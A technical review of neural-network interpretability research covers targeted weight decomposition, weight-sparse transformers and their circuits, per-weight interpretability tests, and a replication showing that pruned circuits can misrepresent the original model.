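Decomposing a whole model takes a lot of computation, much of which goes into behaviour a researcher may not care about. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) decomposes only the weights that matter for a chosen set of texts. Training alternates between these target texts and ordinary text. On target texts, the subcomponents must reproduce the output while adversarial masks remove the remainder matrix. On ordinary text, the remainder stays fully on, so it can contain every mechanism the target texts never use.

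The ordinary text is necessary because target texts cover only some of the directions that activations can take, and without other data the subcomponents are arbitrary in the remaining directions. When Vigouroux and Sharkey left out the ordinary text, the subcomponents reproduced the target outputs, but removing them did heavy damage elsewhere.

For the same 67-million-parameter model, the researchers chose CSS, the language that describes the layout of web pages, as the target. This decomposition took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition and produced 1,638 subcomponents instead of 9,972. A model made only of these subcomponents behaved much like the original on CSS, with a KL divergence of about 0.6. On every other language tested, the divergence was at least 2, and on English the model mostly repeated "the". Many of the subcomponents are also useful outside CSS, so removing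 all of them would affect more than CSS. But some were specific to CSS, including one that responds to indentation in CSS and not in Python.

Vigouroux and Sharkey also edited a larger model, with 12 layers and 85 million parameters outside its embeddings. It had memorised two very common lines of Python, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". The decomposition found 248 subcomponents for the two lines. Removing the ones specific to a line stopped the model from completing it and left predictions on other text almost unchanged. They then swapped the write directions within two pairs of subcomponents, and the model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np". This is stronger evidence than good reconstruction, because training never rewarded the subcomponents for behaving correctly after a swap. However, they tried only these two pairs, and short memorised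 phrases are among the easiest things to edit.

### Whether weights add up

All versions of the method assume that a weight matrix is a sum of separate mechanisms. Olah and colleagues used to make the same assumption and now doubt it. In their counterexample, a network must double two features but has only one dimension to store them in. The network puts the features in opposite directions, one positive and one negative, and a single weight of 2 then doubles both. Adding a separate weight of 2 for each feature would give 4, so the shared weight is more like the maximum of the two than their sum.

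No decomposition that meets the requirements can separate the two mechanisms. Suppose we split the weight of 2 into a + b, with a needed for the positive feature and b for the negative one. On positive inputs, b must be removable, so a has to be 2 and b has to be 0. On negative inputs, a must be removable, so b has to be 2 and a has to be 0. These values contradict each other, so the weight must remain a single part with two uses, and the frequency loss cannot split it.

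One could accept this and say that the network really has one mechanism, which doubles whatever it receives. Olah and colleagues concede that this view is tempting when the weight is perfectly shared, but they find it less natural when features lie at other angles and share their weights only partly, as in their toy model of interference. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* does not answer the objection directly. It reports subcomponents that have two unrelated functions, depending on the sign of the input, and these look much like the counterexample. How often a language model shares weights in this way is unknown.

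### Dependence on the training objective

As with Jacobian sparse autoencoders, sparsity is weak evidence here because the training rewards it. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that their losses are only proxies. They want a short description of the computation, but the losses favour a short description of the weights in use. The researchers also have no general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is.

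If the subcomponents reflect the network's own structure, independent decompositions should find the same ones. Across decompositions of the 67-million-parameter model from different random starts, the best-matching subcomponents had average cosine similarities of only about 0.48 for write directions and 0.51 for read directions. Targeted decompositions agreed more closely, at least on the two Python lines. Of the 77 subcomponents in the joint decomposition of both lines, 69 had a strong match in a separate decomposition of one line or the other. The details of the full decomposition therefore depend partly on chance, but the successful swap and the stable number of subcomponents suggest that the decomposition isn't arbitrary.

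Redundancy is harder to handle. When either of two parts is enough to produce an output, training can wrongly mark one as removable, and adversarial masks cannot reveal the mistake while the other part stays in place. Vigouroux and Sharkey warn that a decomposition could miss such backup mechanisms, and that the risk may be greater in the targeted version, where the remainder absorbs whatever the subcomponents leave out.

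The models are also very small by current standards. Vigouroux and Sharkey estimate that fully decomposing a leading language model would require scaling up by several orders of magnitude, with no known mechanisms to check the result against. Even for the four-layer model, the decomposition processed about 13 billion tokens, a quarter of what the model had trained on, and needed a much larger network to predict the importance values. Targeted decomposition reduces the work, but only for behaviour that a researcher already knows to look for.

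## Training networks with few nonzero weights

Parameter decomposition looks for simple parts in a dense weight matrix. The alternative is to train a network in which most weights are exactly zero, so that a person can study its units and weights directly. Such a network predicts less well than a dense one of the same size and needs far more computation than a dense one that predicts equally well.

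### Pruning a finished network

The older way to get a sparse network is pruning, which deletes weights after training. In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) tested whether pruning makes image classifiers easier to interpret. They deleted a fifth of the remaining weights in each round. After eight rounds, 16.8% of the weights were left, and accuracy still matched that of the original network. They measured interpretability with network dissection, a method for finding units that respond to concepts a person would recognise. Pruning removes connections but no units, and the number of such units stayed about the same until the network had lost so many weights that its accuracy fell too.

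*Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports a similarly disappointing result for a vision transformer, where pruning made the weights more modular but not the computation. This may be partly because ordinary pruning stops too early. With 16.8% of its weights left, a unit with 1,000 inputs still has 168 connections. Pruning also starts from a solution that the network found without a penalty on connections, and there may be little pressure to reorganise that solution.

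### Keeping the largest weights during training

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, impose the limit while the network is still learning, and they go much further. In their sparsest models about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The models resemble GPT-2, usually with eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 units, and they learn to predict Python code. Every training step has two parts:

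1. Update all the weights with AdamW, a common variant of gradient descent.
2. In each matrix, keep the entries with the largest absolute values and set the others to zero.

The same fraction of entries stays nonzero in every matrix, and the limit also applies to the biases and token embeddings. Training begins with a dense network, and the number of nonzero weights allowed falls steadily over the first half of training (the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models), then stays constant.

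Training determines which connections exist as well as how strong they are, because the researchers compute gradients for all weights, so a weight that was set to zero can become nonzero again. Suppose a matrix may keep two of its four weights, and after one step they are 0.90, −0.40, 0.35 and 0.05. The last two are set to zero. If the next step moves the second weight to −0.30 and the third from 0 to 0.32, the third is kept and the second is set to zero. Real steps are much smaller, so only the weakest nonzero weights are likely to be replaced.

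The models also have a mild limit on how many activations can be nonzero. At each point where a block reads from the residual stream, writes to it or computes something in between, only the largest quarter of the activations stay nonzero. The limit does not apply to the residual stream itself.

Several smaller changes support the method. A dense table with one entry for every pair of tokens adds a score that depends only on the latest token, so the sparse weights don't have to store which token usually follows which. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens the table has about 4.2 million entries, but each has an obvious meaning. Every neuron keeps at least four nonzero weights, to reduce the risk that it stops responding to anything. The learning rate also has to rise as the number of nonzero weights falls, and the gradual tightening brought no benefit without this. Gao and colleagues also tried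 an older method, which uses a smooth penalty instead of a fixed limit, on a toy language task, and its loss was slightly higher at every level of sparsity.

### Why few connections keep concepts apart

The loss alone does not favor readable coordinates for a dense network's residual stream, but a limit on nonzero weights does. Rotating the two-unit stream in the earlier example raised the number of nonzero weights from four to eight without changing what the network computes, so a limit would favor the unrotated version.

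The waste grows with the number of units that share a concept. If five neurons write a concept to the stream and five others read it, storing it in one unit of the stream takes 10 weights, and spreading it over ten units takes 100. A network that stores the concept in one unit can use the other 90 weights to lower its loss elsewhere.

Weight decay favours spreading a connection over many weights because it penalises the sum of their squares. One weight of 1 has a squared size of 1, while four parallel weights of 0.25, which together pass on the same amount, have a total squared size of only 0.25. A penalty on the number of nonzero weights would favour the single weight.

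Gao and colleagues found that the separation is incomplete. Some concepts, especially in harder tasks, are still spread across several units that also have other functions, though much less than in dense models. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition may be useful to a network, or that their models are too narrow, with thousands of units compared with the millions of features in sparse autoencoders.

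Leo Gao writes in a short post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, that sparse weights are a straightforward way to ensure that the interactions between features are sparse and that there are no interference weights. Both follow immediately if each unit is a feature, but units that still have several meanings can have useless connections.

### Sparse weights, sparse activations and experts

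Researchers use "sparse" for several designs that affect the connections between units very differently. In an activation-sparse network, few units are active at a time. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many MLP blocks, called experts.

| Design | What is mostly zero or unused | Does this change with the input? | Connections open to one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
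| Weight-sparse | weights | no | a few |
| Activation-sparse | activations | yes | all |
| Mixture of experts | whole MLP blocks | yes | all within its expert |

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes an activation-sparse language model, whose MLP blocks keep only their largest activations. Its neurons mostly have one meaning each, and the main model scored 0.866 in an automated test of interpretability. Sparse activations make the units easier to name, but they don't reduce the number of possible connections between them. If two layers have 1,000 units each and 10 are active in each layer, only 100 connections matter for a given token. The next token may use a different 100, and over a long text all million could matter. With sparse weights, the list of possible connections is short and the same for every text.

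Gao and colleagues found that making the weights sparser also made the residual stream sparser, even though training did not directly encourage this. Adding a moderate limit on activations improved the balance between ability and interpretability, but a strict limit made it worse. Sparser weights also let more units be active before the units took on several meanings. They hope that experts will similarly allow a network to have more nonzero weights, since each input would use only some of them. They call existing mixture-of-experts models dense because almost all the weights inside each expert are nonzero.

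### Capability, width and the number of weights

Gao and colleagues measure a model's ability by its loss on Python code, and its interpretability by the number of connections in the smallest circuits that can do each of 20 simple coding tasks. For a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the loss worse.

Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant improves both. For example, a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix with 10,000 nonzero weights gives each unit ten incoming connections. Doubling the width on both sides makes the matrix 2,000 by 2,000, so the same number of weights gives each unit five. The wider network can still do everything the narrow one could, because the extra units can be left unconnected, and there are more places to put the weights. The positions of the 10,000 weights can carry about 8 bits of information per weight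 in the smaller matrix and about 10 in the larger one. A sparse network therefore stores some of what it learns in which connections exist, rather than in their strengths.

Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping their models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still describe this as a challenge. Training for longer lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger, so it does not solve the problem.

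Circuit size is only one aspect of interpretability. A unit that is simply on or off is easier to explain than one whose exact strength matters. Gao and colleagues therefore restricted every unit in a circuit to two values and measured how much the loss rose. Although the measurements were very noisy, the loss rose less in wider models and in models with more nonzero weights. The second result is the reverse of the one for circuit size, possibly because a network with few connections has to pass more information along each of them.

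The evidence on scaling also comes mostly from small models with narrow training data. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained sparse models on short English stories instead of code and found that they usually had smaller circuits than a dense model, though less clearly on one of three tasks. Scaling looks more promising for sparse activations. *Sparse Transformer* fits a power law to width, sparsity and loss, and concludes that a moderate increase in width can make up for extreme sparsity. That result does not show how removing weights affects a network.

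### Why sparse models cost so much

According to Gao and colleagues, a weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of comparable ability, both in training and in use. Multiplications by zero can be skipped, but this is hard to exploit on graphics processors (GPUs), which get most of their speed from multiplying large rectangular blocks of numbers at once.

The nonzero weights in a sparse model are scattered across each matrix. A block of 128 by 256 has 32,768 entries, so even if only 1 in 1,000 is nonzero, it contains about 33 nonzero weights on average. Almost no block is empty, so the GPU has to process nearly all of them in full. The sparse model therefore takes as much compute as a dense model of the same width but is only as capable as a much smaller one.

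A GPU can also process the nonzero weights one at a time on its general-purpose cores. But on the H100, a widely used chip, these cores perform about 60 trillion operations a second, while the circuits that multiply blocks perform about 989 trillion. In Gao and colleagues' tests, using the general-purpose cores was faster only when less than 1% of the weights were nonzero. Recent GPUs also have a faster mode for matrices with two zeros in every group of four entries, but it can at most double the speed, and the gain was smaller in practice. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) describes the same problem for sparse activations, where the official software for sparse operations often runs slower than the dense version despite doing far less arithmetic.

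During training, even the weights at zero take compute and memory. The researchers need gradients for the whole matrix, because a zero weight can become nonzero again only if they compute its gradient. AdamW also stores two running averages for every weight. When Gao and colleagues kept only the most important averages, the network learned less well. Gradually tightening the limit on nonzero weights adds to the compute, because the network is far from sparse for much of its training. Many neurons also end up dead, which wastes some of the computation.

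Some of this gap comes from the software, because Gao and colleagues chose quick experiments over efficient code. Drori's version of the training code ran about three times faster in his tests, but that is a small improvement next to a factor of a hundred. Gao and colleagues argue that part of the gap is permanent. A chip that fetches each weight separately needs extra wiring, which takes up space that a dense design could use for more multiplications.

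They therefore don't expect weight-sparse models ever to match the most capable dense ones. They would like to build a series of increasingly capable sparse models, up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and learn which circuit patterns recur. If dense models use the same patterns, researchers would know what to look for in them. OpenAI also hopes for more efficient ways to train interpretable models, which might be easier to use in products.

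### Testing one weight at a time

If sparse training works as intended, one should be able to say what a single weight is for. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, test this automatically and without choosing a task first. For a nonzero weight in an MLP block, they proceed as follows:

1. Set the weight to zero, run the model on a body of text, and find the positions where its predictions change most.
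2. Show these positions to a language model, with eight tokens of context on each side. The language model writes 100 short Python functions, each of which tries to identify the positions where the weight matters.
3. For each function, run the sparse model with the weight switched on only at the positions that the function selects, then with the weight on only at all the others.
4. Keep the function with the best score and test it on new text.

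The score depends on how much of the weight's effect returns in each run. Let Δ be the rise in the loss when the weight is zero everywhere. Then

recovery = 1 − (rise in the loss with the weight on only at selected positions) / Δ

inverse = 1 − (rise in the loss with the weight on only at the other positions) / Δ

score = the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse

Suppose zeroing a weight raises the loss by 0.0004. With the weight on only at the positions a function selects, the loss is 0.00004 above normal, so the recovery is 0.9. With the weight on only at the other positions, the loss is 0.00038 above normal, so the inverse is 0.05. The score is 0.9. To pass, a function must score at least 0.75 and select no more than half of all positions. A function that selected half the positions at random would score about 0.5 and fail. For one weight in Gao and colleagues' model, a function that selects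 the words "import" and "from" had a recovery of 100% and an inverse of 0%.

The table gives the share of sampled nonzero weights that passed. Drori's two models have the same architecture and training text. Pythia-70M is an ordinary dense model trained on general text.

| Model | Same text as the description | One new sample of text | Robust: ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
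| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

A weight counted as robust only if its average score over the ten samples was clearly high enough and reliably above the score of an uninformative description. This requirement removed most of the dense models' apparent successes. In the sparse models, about 85–90% of the variation in scores between weights was stable across samples, compared with 47% in Pythia.

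The study's abstract gives the share of interpretable weights as 12–31%, a range that matches none of these columns and that the paper never defines. It probably covers only weights with a large effect on the loss, since the paper elsewhere gives 20–30% for those weights in the sparse models. A workshop abstract of the same work, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, based on one new sample of text.

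The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, at 9.6% and 1.5%, a roughly sixfold difference. Gao and colleagues' model and Pythia also process different kinds of text, and the rigid patterns of code may be easier to describe. In addition, a dense network spreads its computation over many weights, so removing one barely changes the loss. No sampled weight in Pythia changed the loss by 0.0001 or more when removed. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights that met this threshold passed the robust test. Part of the difference may therefore reflect how hard small effects are to measure, although Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report that the models rank in the same order when the comparison is limited to weights with effects of similar size.

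The order of the four models is more meaningful than the absolute rates. Using another language model to write the functions changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points but left the order the same. The paper also concludes that the great majority of all weights in the sparse models have an explanation, because a weight of zero needs none. Since 98 or 99% of the weights are zero, this would be true even if none of the nonzero weights had an explanation. At least 85% of the nonzero weights still lack a robust description.

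Some of those may only need a better language for the descriptions. Most of the functions check a single token, and a few check its neighbours. One weight in Gao and colleagues' model makes a closing quotation mark less likely while the text is still inside a string. For that weight, the best function that used only the current token scored −0.98, and one that could also use the previous eight scored 0.83. The functions also can't express a condition such as "this phrase refers to a person". Even a perfect function would show only when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the computation.

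The descriptions show details that a unit's activation hides. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model appears to detect numbers, but its nine incoming weights respond to different cases, such as numbers with one, two or three digits. In Drori's sparse model, a neuron that seems to detect verbs of speech has 86 incoming weights. Some raise its activation on "said" and "whispered", and others lower it on "thought" and "believed", which might otherwise activate it too. Only the 20 strongest weights had effects large enough to study, and some of their descriptions failed the test.

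### Bridges to a dense model

All the models people use are dense, so Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside the dense one and connected the two with bridges, one before every attention block and every MLP block. Each bridge has an encoder, which converts the dense model's residual stream into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which converts it back. The decoder is a single matrix, and the encoder is a matrix followed by a step that keeps only the largest values.

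Besides the ordinary prediction loss, training penalises three things:

- the error of each encoder and decoder in predicting one model's stream from the other's;
- the change in the predictions when the dense model runs as far as a bridge and the sparse model takes over;
- the change when the sparse model runs first and the dense model takes over.

These hybrid runs make bridges more demanding than a translation between two finished networks. A sparse model that reached the right answer by its own steps would fail whenever it had to continue from the dense model's intermediate state. Training would ideally cover every mixture of sparse and dense blocks, but a four-layer model has eight blocks and therefore 256 mixtures, so Gao and colleagues use only those that switch between the models once. Even if the two models agreed completely at the switching points, their blocks could still compute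 those outputs differently, which is also the weakness of a transcoder.

To test whether the two models correspond, they changed one unit of the sparse model and transferred the change to the dense one. They subtracted the unit's activation on the given prompt from its activation on a contrasting prompt, multiplied the result by the unit's row in the bridge, and added the product to the dense model's activations. For example, if the unit was 2 after a double quotation mark in the given prompt and −1 after a single one in the contrasting prompt, they added −3 times the row. For a weaker intervention, they added only a fraction of this.

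In the first experiment, the unit distinguished between single and double quotation marks. The prompt contained a string that opened with a double quotation mark, and the change made the dense model much more likely to close it with a single one. The second experiment used Python lines that end in "True". If such a line begins with "while", a colon must come next, and if it begins with "return", a new line must come next. The researchers found a unit that was strongly negative on lines beginning with "while", "if" or "except", and changed its value on a "return" line to resemble its value on a "while" line. The dense model became more likely to write a colon, but the effect was weaker than with the quotation marks.

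The experiments show that some units of the sparse model match directions that the dense model uses. They are preliminary because they cover only two hand-picked units and a dense model with only four layers, and a matching direction doesn't prove that both models compute it in the same way. Gao and colleagues also note that sparse and dense models predict largely the same tokens poorly, agreeing about as much as two dense models trained from different random starts. This is weaker evidence, because two models could easily predict a rare word poorly for unrelated reasons.

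Bridges still require training a sparse model that performs about as well as the dense one, which takes a lot of compute. For the largest models, Gao and colleagues therefore propose that the sparse model cover only a narrow set of texts that matter for safety, such as those where a model might deceive its user or refuse a request.

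## Circuits extracted from weight-sparse networks

The sparse models that Gao and colleagues compare still have about 1 to 15 million nonzero weights, far too many to read one by one. To find the few that matter for a task, they switch off as much of the trained model as they can and study what is left. The result therefore depends on both the network and how they choose what to switch off. A replication by Drori found that this step can produce small, readable circuits that describe the model inaccurately.

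### Learning which nodes to keep

In each of the 20 tasks, the model has to choose between two next tokens in a piece of Python code. In one, it has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to write "in" if the line is a "for" loop and a colon if it is a "while" loop.

In these circuits, a node is a unit at one place in the computation: a channel of the residual stream as a block reads it or writes to it, an MLP neuron, or one channel of an attention head's queries, keys or values. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. A neuron that reads one channel and writes to another therefore forms a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

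Every node has a mask parameter t between −1 and 1. If t is above zero, the node works normally. Otherwise the algorithm holds it at its mean activation over the training text. The same nodes are on or off for every prompt and every token. Pruning leaves the network's weights as they are and adjusts only the mask parameters, by gradient descent on

task loss + c × (number of nodes left on)

The researchers start their search for good settings at c = 0.0001. At that value, switching off 100 nodes is worthwhile if it raises the task loss by less than 0.01.

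An on/off switch has no useful gradient, because moving t from 0.10 to 0.09, for example, doesn't change its output. In the backward pass, Gao and colleagues replace this zero slope with the slope of a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The gradient is then approximate, but the optimiser can use it to push some nodes towards zero and bring others back.

After this training, the researchers search for the number of nodes that just reaches a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token if the model is equally confident on every prompt. They also rescale and shift the circuit's final scores for the tokens, because the pruned models are badly calibrated, and they say it is unclear whether this is principled. The results depend heavily on the pruning settings, so they run 256 pruning jobs to tune them for every combination of model and task.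 The early jobs generally give poor circuits. Pruning with learned masks still gives much smaller circuits than ranking the nodes by gradient attribution.

### Sixteen times fewer edges

Gao and colleagues pruned a sparse model and a dense model that had about the same loss on Python code. At any target task loss, the sparse model's circuits had roughly 16 times fewer edges than the dense model's, using a geometric mean over tasks, which keeps one task with a huge circuit from dominating the average.

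Counting edges favours sparse models. If ten nodes in a circuit feed ten others, a dense model can have 100 edges between them. A sparse model in which each of the first ten nodes keeps only two connections has 20, but a reader still has to understand the same number of nodes. *Sparse but Not Simpler* reports that after a vision transformer lost 90% of its weights, its circuits contained about nine times fewer weights than the dense model's but slightly more nodes. That model was trained dense, and models trained with sparse weights may behave differently. Drori counts nodes and still usually finds smaller circuits in models trained with sparse weights, so counting edges probably doesn't fully explain why their circuits are smaller.

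Gao and colleagues' circuits pass tests of both sufficiency and necessity. The sufficiency result is weak evidence, because the pruning optimised for low loss with all other nodes held at their means. The necessity result is more informative, because the pruning did not optimise for it. When the researchers hold only the circuit's nodes at their means, the model does the task very badly. The model therefore depends on these nodes for the task, but they could still function differently in the full model than in the circuit.

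### How the model closes a string

The researchers studied three small circuits by hand to find out whether they were also understandable. They chose tasks that looked simple and spent about a day on each, removing unnecessary nodes that the algorithm had left in and checking their descriptions of the circuits with activation patching.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges, which Gao and colleagues draw in full. It works in four steps:

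1. Two neurons in the first MLP block each read one channel of the token embeddings. One neuron detects an opening double quotation mark, and the other detects a single one. This takes two edges.
2. Both neurons write to the same two channels of the residual stream, which takes four edges. The first channel is positive after either kind of mark. The second is positive after a double mark and negative after a single one.
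3. In layer 10, one attention head uses the first channel as its key and the second as its value, which takes two edges. The head's query is a positive constant that comes from a bias, so it needs no edge.
4. The head writes the value to another channel at the current position, which takes the last edge. The sign of this channel determines which closing mark the model predicts.

In simplified numbers, the first two steps amount to a sum and a difference:

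| Token | Double-mark neuron | Single-mark neuron | First channel (sum) | Second channel (difference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens with a double mark | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Opens with a single mark | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Anything else | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sum determines where the head attends, and the difference determines what it copies. For example, if the attention score is 6 at the opening mark and 0 at 20 other positions, the head gives the opening mark about 95% of its attention.

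Some of the checks cover the full range of training text, not just the task. The channel that the head writes to is positive inside strings with double quotation marks, negative inside strings with single quotation marks and close to zero elsewhere, though Gao and colleagues say they picked this example because it is so clean. Fixing the query at a constant raised the model's loss by 0.000026 per token, while removing the head's output raised it by 0.000147. The query is therefore not quite constant, but treating it as constant loses less than a fifth of the head's effect on the loss.

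The two neurons, the query–key channel and the value channel have 41 edges in all, including the nine in the circuit. Someone who started from these four parts without knowing the task would have only 32 extra edges to sort through. A single neuron in a dense model has thousands of edges. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that one could understand this circuit without any prompts from the task.

### Counting brackets

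In the second task, the model has to close a flat Python list with one bracket and a nested list with two. The embedding of an opening bracket writes to three channels. A head in layer 2 adds these up in a value channel, which is active at each opening bracket. The head's query is almost zero, so it attends equally to all earlier tokens and outputs the average of the value channel over the text so far. The model uses this average to measure nesting depth.

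A head in layer 4 thresholds the depth, which it uses as its query. The head has an attention sink, a learned constant that absorbs its attention unless some position has a higher score. Only a large depth produces a score above the sink, and the head then makes a double closing bracket more likely.

An average is a poor way to count, because it also depends on the length of the text. In the following invented example, each opening bracket counts as 1 and the threshold is 0.15:

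| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Predicted ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | one bracket (right) |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | two brackets (right) |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | one bracket (wrong) |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray opening bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | two brackets (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues found both mistakes in the unpruned model. A stray bracket in a comment made the model close a flat list with two brackets. As they lengthened a nested list, the depth channel weakened and the model began to close the list with only one bracket. This is stronger evidence than the tests of sufficiency and necessity, because the circuit predicted errors on inputs unlike those used to find it.

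Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. They may average in the same way, which would support the hope that researchers can learn from sparse models what to look for in dense ones. But a model could lose track of brackets in a long list for other reasons, and Gao and colleagues don't report finding the averaging head in a dense model.

The description is also less complete than the one for strings. It covers six channels with 283 edges and omits 11 attention channels in layer 3 and 48 neurons in layer 7, which have another 1,217 edges. To justify this, the researchers showed that the omitted parts mostly repeat or amplify what the six channels do. For example, layer 3 also writes to the depth channel. Removing this contribution raised the loss by 0.004 per token, while replacing it with a multiple of layer 2's output, plus a constant, raised it by only 0.0007. They then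 removed layer 3's contribution and scaled up layer 2's to compensate. They warn that such rescaling can hide superposition if used freely.

### Tracking a variable

In the third task, a variable called "current" starts as either a set or an empty string. Later, the model has to follow the variable's name with ".add" for a set or "+=" for a string. Gao and colleagues believe that the model does this in two steps. One head copies the name "current" to the token that shows the type. When the name appears again, a second head uses it to find that token and copies the type to the new position.

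The paper describes this circuit as only partly understood, because its channels don't divide neatly into parts with one meaning each. It still presents the circuit as an example of a partly readable computation.

| Task | Parts described | All edges of these parts | Could one trace it without prompts from the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing strings | 2 neurons, 1 query–key channel, 1 value channel | 41 | probably |
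| Counting brackets | 6 channels | 283, plus 1,217 for omitted parts | probably not |
| Tracking a variable | 4 query–key channels, 3 value channels | 100 | perhaps not |

The last column gives the researchers' own answers. The three tasks were chosen for their simplicity, but the researchers expect that a person could find the circuit from the weights for only one of them.

### A replication in English

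In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori applied the same approach to two-layer models trained on simple English stories. One model was dense, and the other three had between 1 in 64 and 1 in 500 of their weights left. He used three tasks:

- choosing "he" or "she" after a name, as in "when leo ran to the beach, he";
- a simplified version of IOI, choosing "him" or "her" to match the first of two names, as in "when rita was at the house, alex hugged her";
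- choosing between a question mark and a full stop.

On the first two tasks, all the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one at the same task loss. On the third, only two of them did, and the difference was smaller. The models had different numbers of nonzero weights, so the comparison is rough.

The circuits also looked interpretable. In the IOI circuit, one head picks up the gender of the first name by attending mainly to the beginning of the prompt and reading from value nodes that respond to male or female names. But Drori based this description on activations in the pruned model, and he found four kinds of mismatch between pruned models and the originals.

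In the most striking example, Drori changed the pronoun task into a nonsensical one, where the right next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. There is no reason to expect the original model to do this, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did it with over 95% accuracy. The ordinary pronoun task took about 10 nodes for a similar loss, so a real ability does seem to need a smaller circuit. But 30 nodes would normally count as a small circuit, and the circuit's good performance doesn't show whether the model has the ability.

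Pruning can do this because there are so many possible circuits, with about 10⁸⁷ ways to pick 30 nodes from 10,000. The model already distinguishes male from female names, and some of these subsets happen to connect this information to the wrong words. Drori also cites earlier work in which similar masks made networks with random weights do well on vision tasks.

In the second mismatch, the pronoun circuit left out an important step, which is locating the name. In the original model, the head that carries the name's gender attends strongly to the name. The circuit contains no query or key nodes for this head, so its attention is uniform. Averaging over the whole sentence still gives the name's gender, because the circuit keeps only value nodes that are nearly inactive except on names. The original model has to attend to the name because many of its other value channels are active on other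 words, and uniform attention would mix them all in.

Third, some nodes have different meanings in the pruned and original models. One node is negative on female names in the pruned model but positive on male names in the original. Another appears to detect questions in the pruned model, but in the original its activation at the end of a sentence does not predict whether the sentence is a question. Pruning can have this effect without changing the node itself, because a node that sums ten inputs computes something different when eight of them are held at zero.

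The last mismatch is that a pruned circuit can behave differently from the original model on new inputs. Drori pruned for IOI using only prompts where the two names had opposite genders. One circuit that works on these prompts chooses the pronoun that matches the first name, and another chooses the pronoun that doesn't match the second. Given "when rita was at the house, mia hugged", the first circuit chooses "her" and the second chooses "him". The original model is right on 81% of prompts with two names of the same gender, so it can't rely mainly on the second rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability when the genders matched.

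Other researchers have also found different circuits by searching one network repeatedly, but those circuits were largely interchangeable, whereas Drori's make opposite predictions. Adding prompts with two names of the same gender would probably solve this problem. It would not help with a distinction the researcher has not thought of, and unforeseen inputs are a large part of why researchers want to know the mechanism.

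### How normalisation helps a small circuit

Drori traced part of the circuits' good performance to layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by its scale. Pruning removes most of what the blocks write to the stream, so the divisor shrinks and the remaining contributions are amplified.

Suppose that 100 nodes each add 0.1 in the direction that favours the right answer, and a circuit keeps five of them:

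| | Total in the right direction | Size of the stream | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 10 | 20 | 0.5 |
| Circuit of five nodes | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Circuit, with the full model's divisor | 0.5 | 20 | 0.025 |

The five nodes seem to perform the whole task, but they contribute only a twentieth of the signal in the full model. The last step of Gao and colleagues' method rescales the final scores, which can similarly compensate for a weak signal.

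The obvious remedy is to freeze the divisors, which means recording them in the original model and using them in the pruned one. The circuits needed to reach a given loss then became much larger, as we would expect if this explanation is right. It is unclear whether they also became more faithful. On the IOI prompts with matching genders, circuits with frozen divisors did better in the larger of two models but, to Drori's surprise, worse in the smaller one. He had tuned the settings once for each model and task and used them for all 100 runs, so an unlucky choice could have affected every run. He still considers freezing right, but it clearly doesn't solve the whole problem.

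Normalisation can also distort comparisons between models. *Sparse but Not Simpler* prevents the amplification by never letting the divisor fall below its value in the full model. Without this limit, circuits of the dense vision transformer agreed much less with their model's decisions, while those of the model with 90% of its weights pruned changed only a little. The pruned models would therefore have appeared to have smaller circuits than they do if the limit had not been used. Normalisation could distort comparisons between dense and weight-sparse language models in the same way.

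### Whether the fault lies in the pruning

Drori concludes that the pruning algorithm is flawed, but he says his results have little bearing on whether training with sparse weights is a good idea. A network could have simple, readable mechanisms even if this algorithm sometimes returns others.

Drori's evidence also doesn't transfer directly to Gao and colleagues' circuits, because he set switched-off nodes to zero, while they set them to their mean values (mean ablation). He chose zero because it gave smaller circuits, but a commenter on his post reported that mean ablation had usually given smaller ones in their own experiments. Nobody has explained the difference. Drori later thought mean ablation might have been more faithful, but with it he needed about 100 nodes just to match a pronoun to a name.

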